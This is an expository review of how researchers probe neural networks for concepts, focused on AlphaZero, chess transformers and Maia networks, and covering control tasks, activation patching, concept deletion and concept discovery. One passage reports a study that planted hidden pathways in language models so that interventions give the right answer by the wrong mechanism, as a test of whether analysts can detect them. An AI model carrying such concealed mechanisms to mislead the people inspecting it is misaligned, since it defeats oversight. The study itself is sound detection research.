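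An untrained network is a stricter comparison than the raw input. Its random weights mix the inputs into thousands of new numbers, and a probe can exploit the ones that happen to reflect useful combinations of pieces. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews language studies in which probes recover a good deal even from random features. Comparing a probe's results on the raw input, the untrained network and the trained network separates what the network's structure contributes from what training adds.

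Training a probe on random labels tests whether it can learn any labels it is given. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words with their part of speech from the activations of a language model called ELMo. A linear probe got 97.2% right and a small neural network 97.3%. They then gave each distinct word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. The linear probe scored 71.2% on this control and the neural network 92.8%. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control, was 26.0 percentage points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. The neural network's high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes them.

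McGrath and colleagues also used random targets, but drew a new random number for each chess position. Since no position appears in both the training and the test set, memorising doesn't help, and even a powerful probe should score about zero on the test set. This control can expose errors in the procedure, but it is little help in judging how much of a result comes from the probe itself. Belinkov notes a similar difficulty in extending Hewitt and Liang's method from words to whole sentences.

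In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a control better suited to board games. They rearranged the cells of Hex boards at random, using the same rearrangement for every board, and ran an AlphaZero-style network on the results. They then trained a second set of probes to predict the original labels from the network's activations on these shuffled boards. A shuffled board contains the same information, but stones that used to touch no longer do, so the patterns mean nothing in Hex. Shuffling shouldn't affect a linear probe on the raw cells, because the order of the cells makes no difference to its accuracy. A gap in accuracy between the two sets of probes at a later layer must therefore come from how the network processes the board. However, part of that gap might arise only because the network performs poorly on boards unlike any it trained on,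 so high selectivity here isn't conclusive.

Low selectivity isn't conclusive either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone, since the representation may happen to make the task easy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, does not treat low selectivity as evidence that the concept is absent.

### Correlated features

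Even a probe that does almost no computation of its own can detect the wrong thing. Players tend to lose bishops as a game goes on, so a probe for the bishop pair could score well by detecting how many pieces remain. Testing on new positions doesn't help, because the correlation holds there too. McGrath and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a concept from a feature that reliably accompanies it.

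Researchers can control for a correlated feature if they can identify it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's chain of reasoning would succeed in a patching experiment (a kind of intervention described below). States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting how early a state occurred. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same point in the chain. All 50 real probes in the main analysis scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A chess version could shuffle bishop-pair labels among positions with the same number of pieces. This would not control for other correlated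 features, and researchers can't identify all of them.

### Concepts that a probe misses

A layer can encode a concept even when a probe for it scores low. For example, a layer that stores $a$ and $b$ separately also contains their XOR, yet a linear probe for the XOR scores zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can have high total information but low usable information.

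The sparsity penalty can also make a probe miss concepts that are spread over the board. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of 64 activations, one per square, in which the square of the opponent's queen is active if the queen can be captured and everything else is zero. Suppose the active value is 1 and the queen can be captured in half of all positions. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on every square would predict perfectly, but at $\lambda = 0.01$ its penalty would be 0.64. A probe that ignored the activations and always predicted 0.5 would have an average squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.005, so its total loss would be lower. The best probe might use only the squares where queens can most often be captured. If the network used 10 for the active value instead, the activations would carry the same information, but weights of 0.1 would be enough, the penalty would fall to 0.064,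 and the perfect probe would beat the constant one.

Some concepts also include a judgement. A chess engine's score for "threats" depends on which threats exist and on how much the engine's programmers thought each was worth. A network could represent every threat, and a probe for this score could still have a low $r^2$ because the network weighs the threats differently.

### Testing whether the network uses a concept

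A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network does not use. To test whether the network uses it, researchers usually change the activations and check whether the outputs change. In activation patching, they run the network on one position and save some of its activations, then run it on a second position and substitute the saved activations at the same place in the network. The remaining layers run as normal. If the saved activations carry a concept that the network uses, the network's value or policy output should move towards what it would be if the concept held in the second position.

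Another approach is to delete the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Removing detailed part-of-speech information this way cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%.

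The comparison with random deletion matters because deleting many dimensions can itself reduce accuracy. Removing information about grammatical dependencies from BERT reduced accuracy to 7%, but this meant deleting 738 of its 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 at random reduced accuracy to 12%.

Two recent studies show that what a probe can read from a network can differ from what the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, the parts of the network's state corresponding to the objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the same parts, but they no longer influenced the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a language model's activations into separate features and deleted some of them.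 Deleting features chosen with the help of their activity levels changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as deleting those most closely aligned with a probe for true and false statements, so a probe's weights don't identify what a network uses.

Lovering and colleagues used a different test of whether the program uses a concept. They gave it Hex boards where it wins only if it answers an attack with the move the concept calls for. Passing shows that the program can act as the concept requires, but not that it does so by using the representation the probe found. They note that they ran no causal test of that.

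### States that a network never meets

Changing activations can put the network in a state that no real position produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that two activations, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but patching the first number from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Patching can produce points outside the normal region for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

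Chess concepts are entangled in the same way. McGrath and colleagues consider a pinned queen, which on a real board can't move out of danger without exposing its own king to check. Someone editing the activations could switch off "the queen can be captured" and leave "in check" unchanged, but later layers might respond incoherently.

An edit that pushes activations outside their normal range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it triggers a part of the network that real inputs never activate and that happens to produce the expected answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such hidden pathways in four language models to see whether researchers could detect them. Measuring how far the edited activations were from normal ones didn't reliably detect the pathways, and did worse than chance on one of the two tasks. Confining later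 units to their normal range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better, but became unreliable when a pathway used only unusual combinations of normal values.

Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one task and one method. That method searched for a direction that would change the answer, excluding the directions that carry the real signal. Ordinary patching between two real inputs is probably safer than an optimised search, though their check would miss pathways that keep units within their normal range. Nobody has established these rates for chess or Go networks.

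Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful intervention shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that the altered component is the only mechanism or that the effect will occur elsewhere.

### Showing that a concept is unneeded

Networks retain information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe detected its presence with accuracy well above chance. When they shrank the network's state from 600 units to 10, the network performed its task just as well, but the probe's accuracy fell. This suggests that spare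 capacity affects how much unneeded information a network retains, and AlphaZero has a lot of spare capacity.

They also trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help. Probes still identified tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of that improvement over guessing came from word representations learned in an earlier training run. When the networks started from random values, as AlphaZero does, accuracy was 61% to 63%.

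Ravichander and colleagues had built the task, so they could say that the information was unneeded. Deleting a concept from a game network without harming its play would be weaker evidence that the concept was unneeded, since earlier layers might already have used it to work out something else. In Hex, it can be proved from the rules that the colour of a dead stone doesn't affect the outcome, though it is useful to know whether a cell is dead, because playing there wastes a move. No such proof exists for the bishop pair or for most other chess concepts, so a successful chess probe can't by itself show that AlphaZero stores more than winning requires.

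## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

The main evidence that AlphaZero's internal states contain ideas human players use comes from McGrath and colleagues, a DeepMind and Google Brain team that included former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik. They trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps and applied sparse linear probes to every layer of copies of the network saved during training. The network had never seen a human game, so any human concept in it had to come from self-play or the design of the network and its input.

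### The concepts and the positions

Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, evaluates positions with formulas its programmers wrote by hand. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from these formulas, including material (the value of the pieces), mobility (how many squares the pieces attack), king safety, threats, and imbalance. Imbalance compares the mix of pieces on each side and, for example, rewards a pair of bishops over a bishop and a knight. A total score combines them all. The team wrote another 116 concepts themselves, most of them narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

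The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues trained each numerical probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. Some yes/no concepts are rare, so their probes had as few as 50,363 training positions. Because every saved network was tested on the same positions, a change in score from one to the next had to come from the network. Positions from AlphaZero's own games would have changed as its play improved.

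Each concept's scores form a grid, with layers along one side and training steps along the other. One edge holds the scores for the raw input and another holds those for the untrained network, which serve as baselines for every result.

### What the probes found

McGrath and colleagues found that, for many concepts, the probes scored low on the raw input and on the untrained network, and their scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, scores rose steeply over the network's first layers and levelled off, typically after layer 10. This is good evidence that AlphaZero learned to compute these concepts. A second training run, started from different random values, gave similar results.

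The probe for Stockfish's total score reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers at 64,000 training steps, and it did as well or better at later checkpoints. Before 16,000 steps, it explained almost none of the variance in the score.

Concepts about captures become readable gradually from layer to layer because each residual block can pass information only two squares in any direction. A bishop seven squares away from the opposing queen can't affect the activations at the queen's square until the third or fourth block, so a probe for "can capture the queen" can't detect that capture there any earlier.

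Scores for mate threats rise through the whole network. A player faces a mate threat if the opponent could give checkmate immediately, supposing the player passed. Passing is illegal in chess, so the checkmate can't be the next move, but a player who ignores the threat will probably lose. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network's computation includes at least some of the opponent's possible replies, even without the search.

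Other concepts were hard to read. One is the number of a player's own pawns on the same colour of square as the player's only bishop, which matters because those pawns get in the bishop's way. Its score was low even at its peak, and a few concepts scored close to zero everywhere. Many of the failures involve pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may be the cause, since there are more pawns than any other kind of piece and a probe needs more weights to cover them. The bishop concept is also difficult because whether a pawn counts depends on whether two colours match, which is an XOR problem, so the low score doesn't show that AlphaZero lacks the information.

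The results for material are a reason to interpret the baselines cautiously. With the usual piece values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), a player's material is a weighted sum of the input planes. Probes could read each player's material everywhere, including from the raw input. But they could read the difference between the two players' material only after training, and better in deeper layers, even though that difference is also a weighted sum of the input planes.

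The sparsity penalty can account for this. An exact probe for one player's material needs weights that add up to 1,328 (48 squares for pawns and 64 for everything else). At the lightest penalty that McGrath and colleagues used, $\lambda = 0.003$, these weights add about 4 to the loss. Using them still lowers the total loss, because material falls from 39 points at the start of a game to a handful in many endgames, and a guess that is wrong by ten points adds 100. An exact probe for the material difference needs weights that add up to twice as much, which adds about 8. But in most human games the players are within a pawn or two of each other, and always guessing "equal" adds only 4 when the true difference is two points, so the penalised probe does better by ignoring most of the board. (These figures assume unscaled piece values.) When the score rises in the trained network, AlphaZero has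 condensed the material difference into a few strongly active numbers, which a sparse probe can read with only a small penalty.

### Why some scores fall in later layers

In well-trained networks, the probe's scores for Stockfish's measures of threats, material and imbalance peak in an early layer and then drop sharply. By the last layer before the output heads, the probe can no longer detect imbalance. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may use the information in further calculations and then discard it, or may keep it in a nonlinear form that their probe can't detect.

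If the first explanation is right, AlphaZero's last layers hold less information than the early ones, and closer to only what is needed to compute the value and policy. If the second is right, a low score in the last layer is weak evidence of how much information that layer holds.

Some evidence suggests that the network both keeps and overwrites information. McGrath and colleagues used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to measure how individual activations vary with the pieces on the board. One activation, at the network location corresponding to the square e4, tracked a pair of opposing central pawns from the first layer to the twentieth. Another at the same location first tracked an opposing bishop, then an opposing pawn, and finally a knight that attacks e4. McGrath and colleagues point out that piece locations should be worth keeping because the policy has to put its probability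 on legal moves.

The information may also spread over so many activations that the sparsity penalty hides it, or AlphaZero may come to weigh it differently from Stockfish. The results for material point to the second explanation. Stockfish's material score adjusts the value of each piece to the phase of the game and the position. This score becomes harder to read from the activations in later layers, while the plain difference in piece values becomes easier to read. The later layers therefore still record who is ahead in pieces, but less of Stockfish's way of valuing them. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps, although AlphaZero was still improving.

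A more powerful probe could show that AlphaZero had kept imbalance itself only if the probe predicted imbalance better from the last layer than from the raw input. Otherwise, the probe might be computing imbalance from the piece locations.

### How the concepts relate to AlphaZero's value

McGrath and colleagues also ran the analysis in the other direction, using human concepts to predict AlphaZero's value output. Their formula was

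$$\hat v = \tanh(w^\top c + b)$$

where $c$ lists the concept values for a position, $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. They first used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose an extra pawn adds 0.2 inside the brackets and the other pieces have their usual relative values. An extra knight then gives a predicted value of tanh(0.6), or about 0.54, and an extra queen gives tanh(1.8), or about 0.95.

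The fitted weights settled close to the conventional piece values after 128,000 training steps. AlphaZero wasn't given the rule that a rook is worth about five pawns, but learning it helps a network forecast results.

They then used six of Stockfish's broader scores. In the 2022 version of the study, which covers three training runs, material and space (room for the pieces behind the front line) first got weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became important only from about 32,000, when the probe scores also rose. Imbalance got a tiny weight that soon returned to about zero, which fits its disappearance from the last layer.

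Kramnik drew similar conclusions from games between saved versions of AlphaZero, before seeing the other results. The version from 16,000 training steps evaluated material poorly and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. The 32,000-step version evaluated material well but underestimated attacks on the king, and it won only one game in 100 against the version from 64,000 steps.

The regression describes how AlphaZero's value output behaves, using concepts calculated from the board, not read from the network's activations. A network could behave this way without calculating king safety as a separate quantity. The weights also depend on which other concepts are in the formula. Imbalance overlaps with material, so a weight near zero for imbalance means it adds little once material is known.

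### Positions where the probe and Stockfish disagree

The probe for Stockfish's total score made a few very large errors. McGrath and colleagues looked at the worst 0.05%, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did. Black's queen could be taken in all 12.

The likely reason is that the two programs search differently. Stockfish looks further ahead when pieces are being exchanged, so its formulas don't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange and use the network's value for that position, so the network itself has to account for the capture. McGrath and colleagues say that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern by searching for one.

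These errors also suggest that the probe found AlphaZero's own estimate of who is winning, rather than a copy of Stockfish's score. If the activations contained a copy, an attacked queen shouldn't affect the probe's accuracy. The two programs' estimates agree in most positions but differ when a queen is about to be lost, so a probe that had found AlphaZero's estimate would make these errors. The $r^2$ of 0.75 may therefore mostly reflect that both programs are good at judging chess positions.

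### What the list of concepts leaves out

McGrath and colleagues show that AlphaZero computes many things that human players care about. They don't show that it encodes more than winning requires, and their list of concepts could hardly have revealed it. The concepts taken from Stockfish are formulas its programmers wrote to evaluate positions. The custom concepts are mostly forks, pins, checks, captures and pawn weaknesses, which players have names for because they affect results. Even the oddest group, which records whether the human player in the original game went on to capture a piece on a certain square, depends partly on which moves are good.

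Simple probes can read king safety and mate threats from AlphaZero's internal states, although training did not require this and the network could have reached the same values by steps that no human would recognise. These concepts are best understood as intermediate quantities that help with the computation. In that sense, AlphaZero's states contain more than its outputs, neither of which is a list of threats.

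Finding the pieces' locations in AlphaZero's internal states is weaker evidence, because AlphaZero receives the full board and its residual blocks copy their input forward. A network that has to work out the board is a better test. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Adam Karvonen's finding that a language model trained only on written lists of chess moves represents the board and uses it. But predicting the next move requires knowing where the pieces are, so this knowledge is also something the task requires.

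Chess does have facts that provably don't matter. AlphaZero's input includes the last eight positions. Right after a capture, no earlier position can recur and the count of moves without progress resets to zero, so where a knight stood three moves ago can't affect the result or the best moves. A probe could test whether the late layers still encode that square. It would have to beat a probe that sees only the current position, since a knight's present square helps a good deal in predicting where it came from. The list that McGrath and colleagues used has no concept of this kind.

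Their study does contain one sign of information beyond what winning requires, and it comes from AlphaZero's moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs:

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

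Each network strongly prefers one reply, and which one depends on the training run. If the replies are equally good, winning doesn't require preferring either one. The policy has learned something about its own training history, as one would expect from a network that learns to copy its search.

### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a different network, a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, for six concepts, such as control of the centre. Probe accuracy was up to 85% in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deep ones. They concluded that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

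That network learned by imitating Stockfish 16 rather than from self-play (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*). The researchers took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained the transformer on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. Stockfish 16 uses a neural network that learned from an earlier version's human-written rules. Human ideas about chess could therefore have reached the transformer through both the positions and Stockfish, while AlphaZero trained without either.

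How Lomasov and colleagues probed the network may also explain part of the fall. The transformer receives a position followed by one candidate move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. Two of their three probes read only the activations at the move's place in the sequence, for the move the network chose. In early layers these activations probably still identify the move. If it pushes the f-pawn, a probe can predict "advancement of the f/g/h pawns" from the move alone. In later layers the same activations have to become an estimate of the chance of winning, so they may carry less information about the move itself. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The best probe scored 83% to 86% on the four concepts named after pawn or knight play, and 77% to 78% on the other two.

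Lomasov and colleagues report no probes on the raw input or on an untrained network, so it is hard to tell how much the transformer computed. Comparing layers also doesn't show that stronger play goes with concepts that are less human, because all the layers belong to one network of one strength. Comparing AlphaZero at different stages of training comes closer to testing this. Most concepts became easier to read as play improved, except Stockfish's threats and material late in training.

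The study's second test used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings don't help. Expert players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The table shows the accuracy of two kinds of probe trained on standard chess. The concept vector is a direction chosen to rank positions with the concept above positions without it, and logistic regression classifies each position separately.

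| Concept | Concept vector, standard chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a/b/c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f/g/h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
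| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in probe scores on Chess960 as 10% to 20%, but the scores they report fall by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. They take the drop as a sign that the network memorised patterns. The probes themselves could also explain it, because a probe that relied on some feature common in standard positions would do worse in Chess960. Training the probes only on Chess960 positions lowered the scores further for several concepts, but 240 positions are few for a probe that reads 1,024 activations.

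The transformer seems to depend on familiar positions. When Ruoss and colleagues tested a smaller version with 9 million parameters, its rating against other programs fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960. This is not evidence about AlphaZero, which learned from different positions and by a different method.

The two networks also differ in what their last layers have to deliver. AlphaZero's last layer must support a probability for every possible move, whereas the transformer's must support one number for one move. That could be why most concepts level off in AlphaZero and all six fall in the transformer. Ruoss and colleagues give a vivid example of how much the training target matters. When they trained a network to name the best move, its first choice was legal at least 99.5% of the time. When they trained one to estimate the value of legal moves, and then let it choose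 among all moves, its choice was legal at most 10.5% of the time. Training had never corrected its estimates for illegal moves. (It may still have encoded which moves were legal, since the test looked only at its output.)

### Networks that imitate human players

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies the same kind of probing to networks trained to predict the moves of human players of different strengths, including their mistakes. The probes found human concepts in these networks too. Simple concepts were easiest to read in early layers and complex ones emerged later, and many were easier to read in networks that imitated stronger players. This is less surprising than the finding for AlphaZero, which encodes human concepts without having learned from human games.

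In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that takes a player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones, and probed for 172 concepts at 11 rating levels. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical concept the standard deviation across levels was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one level also worked at the others.

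Maia-2 at its weakest setting still encodes threats that its predicted move does not address. This is partly to be expected, because Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any influence, and later layers can carry those early results forward whatever the rating is. The same weights must also predict strong players' moves, so training favors keeping the concepts. Training a network only on weak players' games would favor them less, which may be why the other study found a difference between levels.

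Jiao and colleagues then tested whether this information could be used to choose better moves. They retrained only Maia-2's final layer to choose the best move, with a separate final layer for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on states at the highest rating. But on positions that involved concepts they weren't trained on, the new layers did worse on average than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings.

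They also strengthened parts of the internal state associated with a relevant concept, without retraining Maia-2. The share of best moves rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random parts. McGrath and colleagues did not have this kind of causal evidence for AlphaZero. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports a related effect in Maia-3, a later model, where a higher skill setting brings deeper layers into use while the weights stay the same.

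### Starting from the network instead of a list

Researchers can reduce the bias of a prepared list of concepts by finding patterns in a network's activity before asking what they mean. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method of self-play. They trained simpler replacements for its layers, in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. They then wrote a rule for what a feature seemed to detect and measured the rule's precision and recall. Precision is how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the rule holds.

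A feature for the opponent's knights had 100% precision and recall. One for squares where the opposing queen threatens checkmate had 67% precision and 10% recall, so it responds to only some of these threats. Another was active only on squares of the same colour as the player's own king, with 100% precision and 8.6% recall. This last feature seems to describe the board's geometry more than who is winning, although it could be useful because square colour matters to bishops.

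Lin and colleagues chose which features to present, so we can't estimate from their collection what share of Leela's features make sense to people. *Chessformer* (2026) comes closer to a fair sample. It describes 8,192 features from Maia-3 and illustrates the first 20 from each layer, where the features are in arbitrary order. It reports that interpretable features are common. But Maia-3 learned to imitate human players, so we can't infer from its features how common human concepts are in a network that learned only from self-play.

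## Concepts found in AlphaZero without human labels

Before Lin and colleagues looked for structure in Leela's activations, McGrath and colleagues had tried something similar with AlphaZero. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds a large table of numbers from a small set of recurring patterns. The method approximates a layer's activations, written as a table $\hat{Z}$ of 64 squares by 256 numbers, as

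$$\hat{Z} \approx \Omega F, \qquad \Omega, F \ge 0$$

Each row of $F$, called a factor, is a pattern across the 256 numbers, and $\Omega$ gives how strongly each factor appears on each square. Since no entry is negative, factors can add but never cancel. McGrath and colleagues fitted 36 factors per layer to 10,000 positions, which gave 720 factors over the 20 layers.

Some of the factors make sense to a chess player. One marks squares that a piece can reach diagonally, but in the first layer it only covers moves of up to three squares, so the network seems to need several layers to compute longer moves. A factor in the third layer counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another seems to rate the player's own options, with a high weight on the square of an undefended enemy queen.

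Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. Some could encode facts that winning doesn't require, because factorisation keeps whatever accounts for most of the activations, whether or not it affects play. Others could be useful intermediate quantities that players have no name for, or meaningless blends that appear because 36 was the wrong number of factors. In the 2022 version of their study, McGrath and colleagues concluded that their list of human concepts mostly describes the earlier layers, and that new methods of discovery are needed for the later ones.

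### From search decisions to concept vectors

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed such a method to find ideas that AlphaZero has and human players lack. The revised journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that helps with a task and contains nothing superfluous. It represents each concept as a vector $v$ in the activations of one layer.

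The raw material comes from AlphaZero's search. For a given position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The method looks for

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

The concept must be at least as strong at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected line, and the vector should use as few activations as possible. (The inequality needs a margin in practice, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.)

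Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1) and then (4, 1) along the chosen line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the rejected line. The first activation is higher by 2 in the chosen line at both steps, so a vector with weights of 0.5 and 0 separates the lines by 1 at each step. A weight on the second activation would not help, because it is never higher in the chosen line.

Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They also compare the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off a move or more later, which narrows down the possible vectors. They ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero may have picked between them arbitrarily.

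To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they took positions from its own games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. (Elo is the chess rating scale, and a gap of 75 points predicts a score of about 61% for the stronger side.)

Finding a vector that satisfies the inequalities is weak evidence of a concept. The layer has 16,384 activations, far more than even a hundred inequalities, so some vector will almost always fit. Schut and colleagues accept that some or many of their candidates represent known ideas or apply to only a single position, so they rely mainly on two filters to remove such candidates.

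### The teachability filter

The teachability filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples. For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the vector also separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the full-strength network's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

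They then trained the student to match the teacher's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they agreed with the teacher as often as versions of AlphaZero that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps.

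This is good evidence that the prototypes are instructive, but weaker evidence that each set teaches one particular idea, because students who trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. The students in the published learning curves had also trained for only 16,000 steps, the stage at which Kramnik found that AlphaZero still misjudged material, so they had a lot of ordinary chess left to learn.

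### The novelty filter and the rank comparison

To decide whether a concept is new to humans, Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the same AlphaZero network. They extracted the main directions in which the activations vary for each set, $u_i^h$ for human games and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's. A concept's novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2$$

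The first term is the error left after rebuilding $v$ from $k$ human-game directions, and the second is the error with $k$ AlphaZero directions. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tried. This second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first, and fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both.

They also compared the two sets of activations by rank, the number of independent directions each set spans. Each set came from 17,184 positions, enough that the sample size didn't limit the rank.

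| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Last shared layer (layer 19) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Value head, first layer (20) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Value head, second layer (21) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Policy head (23) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In the last shared layer, AlphaZero's games span 412 (about 5%) more directions than human games. Schut and colleagues read this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. They argued that the difference doesn't come from more varied positions, because the inputs from AlphaZero's games span slightly fewer directions than those from human games.

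That argument doesn't rule it out, because input rank can miss new combinations of familiar elements. For example, if each input is a pair of binary digits, a set containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2, and a larger set that also contains (1, 1) still has rank 2. If a network adds a third number that is 1 only when both digits are 1, the first set still has rank 2, but the larger set has rank 3. The network is the same in both cases, and the extra direction comes from a combination that the first set happened not to include.

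Using a single network is also a problem for the novelty score. Both sets of directions describe how AlphaZero represents positions, not what grandmasters understand about them. If AlphaZero detects an idea in a grandmaster game that both players overlooked, that idea contributes to the "human" directions. The candidate concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions may fit them better even when humans know the idea. The filter is a reasonable way to discard concepts that are common in human play, but some humans may still know a concept that passes it.

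### What the value head keeps

The last shared layer spans over 8,000 directions. The value head first reduces this to 64 numbers, one per square, and its next layer spans only 88 directions although it has room for 256. So most of the narrowing to a single number happens in the value head, after the shared state. This fits the suggestion that a network's shared state can hold more information than each output head uses. It doesn't show that the extra directions are unnecessary, since the policy head still spans 6,771 of them and has to distinguish thousands of possible moves.

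In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues tested their method on labelled concepts, including whether a certain type of piece is on the board, before looking for new ones. The method needed more examples to find piece concepts in the value head than in the policy head. They suggest tentatively that this is because the value head only has to produce one number and so need not preserve information about the pieces, whereas the policy head has to choose which piece to move.

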